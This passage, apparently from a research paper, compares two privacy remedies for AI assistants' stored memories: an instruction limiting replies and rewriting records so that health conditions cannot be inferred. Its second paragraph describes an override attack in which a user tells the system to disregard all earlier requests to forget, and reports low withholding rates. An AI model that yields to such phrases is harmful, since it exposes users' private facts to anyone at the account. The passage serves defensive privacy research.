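A limit on replies takes little time or effort to add and is easy to reverse. But it leaves every record in place, so it gives no protection if a thief, a court or a data buyer obtains R1 to R4. In the experiment by Kaneko and colleagues, the instruction made the store less revealing, but only because it applied from the first session and kept new disclosures from accumulating. It would remove nothing from a store that already contains years of cues.

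The limit can also fail while the provider still holds the store. Xie and colleagues tested a system that keeps the whole conversation in view and can withhold a fact only by following the user's request not to reveal it. They then asked about the fact and told the system to disregard all earlier requests to forget. The system was scored as withholding the fact in only 9.7% of these attempts with GPT-5.6 Luna, and in 25.2% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Anyone who can use the account, such as a family member at a shared computer, could try the same thing. A rewritten record doesn't have this weakness because it no longer contains the fact.

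Rewriting alone has the opposite weakness. Suppose a rewriter weakens the cues in a user's store enough to lower the inferred probability of diabetes from 84% to 7%. If the assistant later guesses that the user counts carbohydrates for insulin and the user says yes, the store contains the fact again despite the edit. An instruction not to presuppose health conditions would make this much less likely. A provider could therefore use both remedies, rewriting to make the condition harder to infer from the store and the instruction to keep the assistant from prompting the user to reveal it. Kaneko and colleagues added each remedy separately, so nobody has yet measured how well the combination works or whether the drawbacks add up.

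The instruction, like a saved deletion request, must not name the deleted value. The experiment's instruction lists only kinds of attribute, such as income or disability. A provider would have to add health conditions to that list for all users, so that the instruction does not single anyone out.
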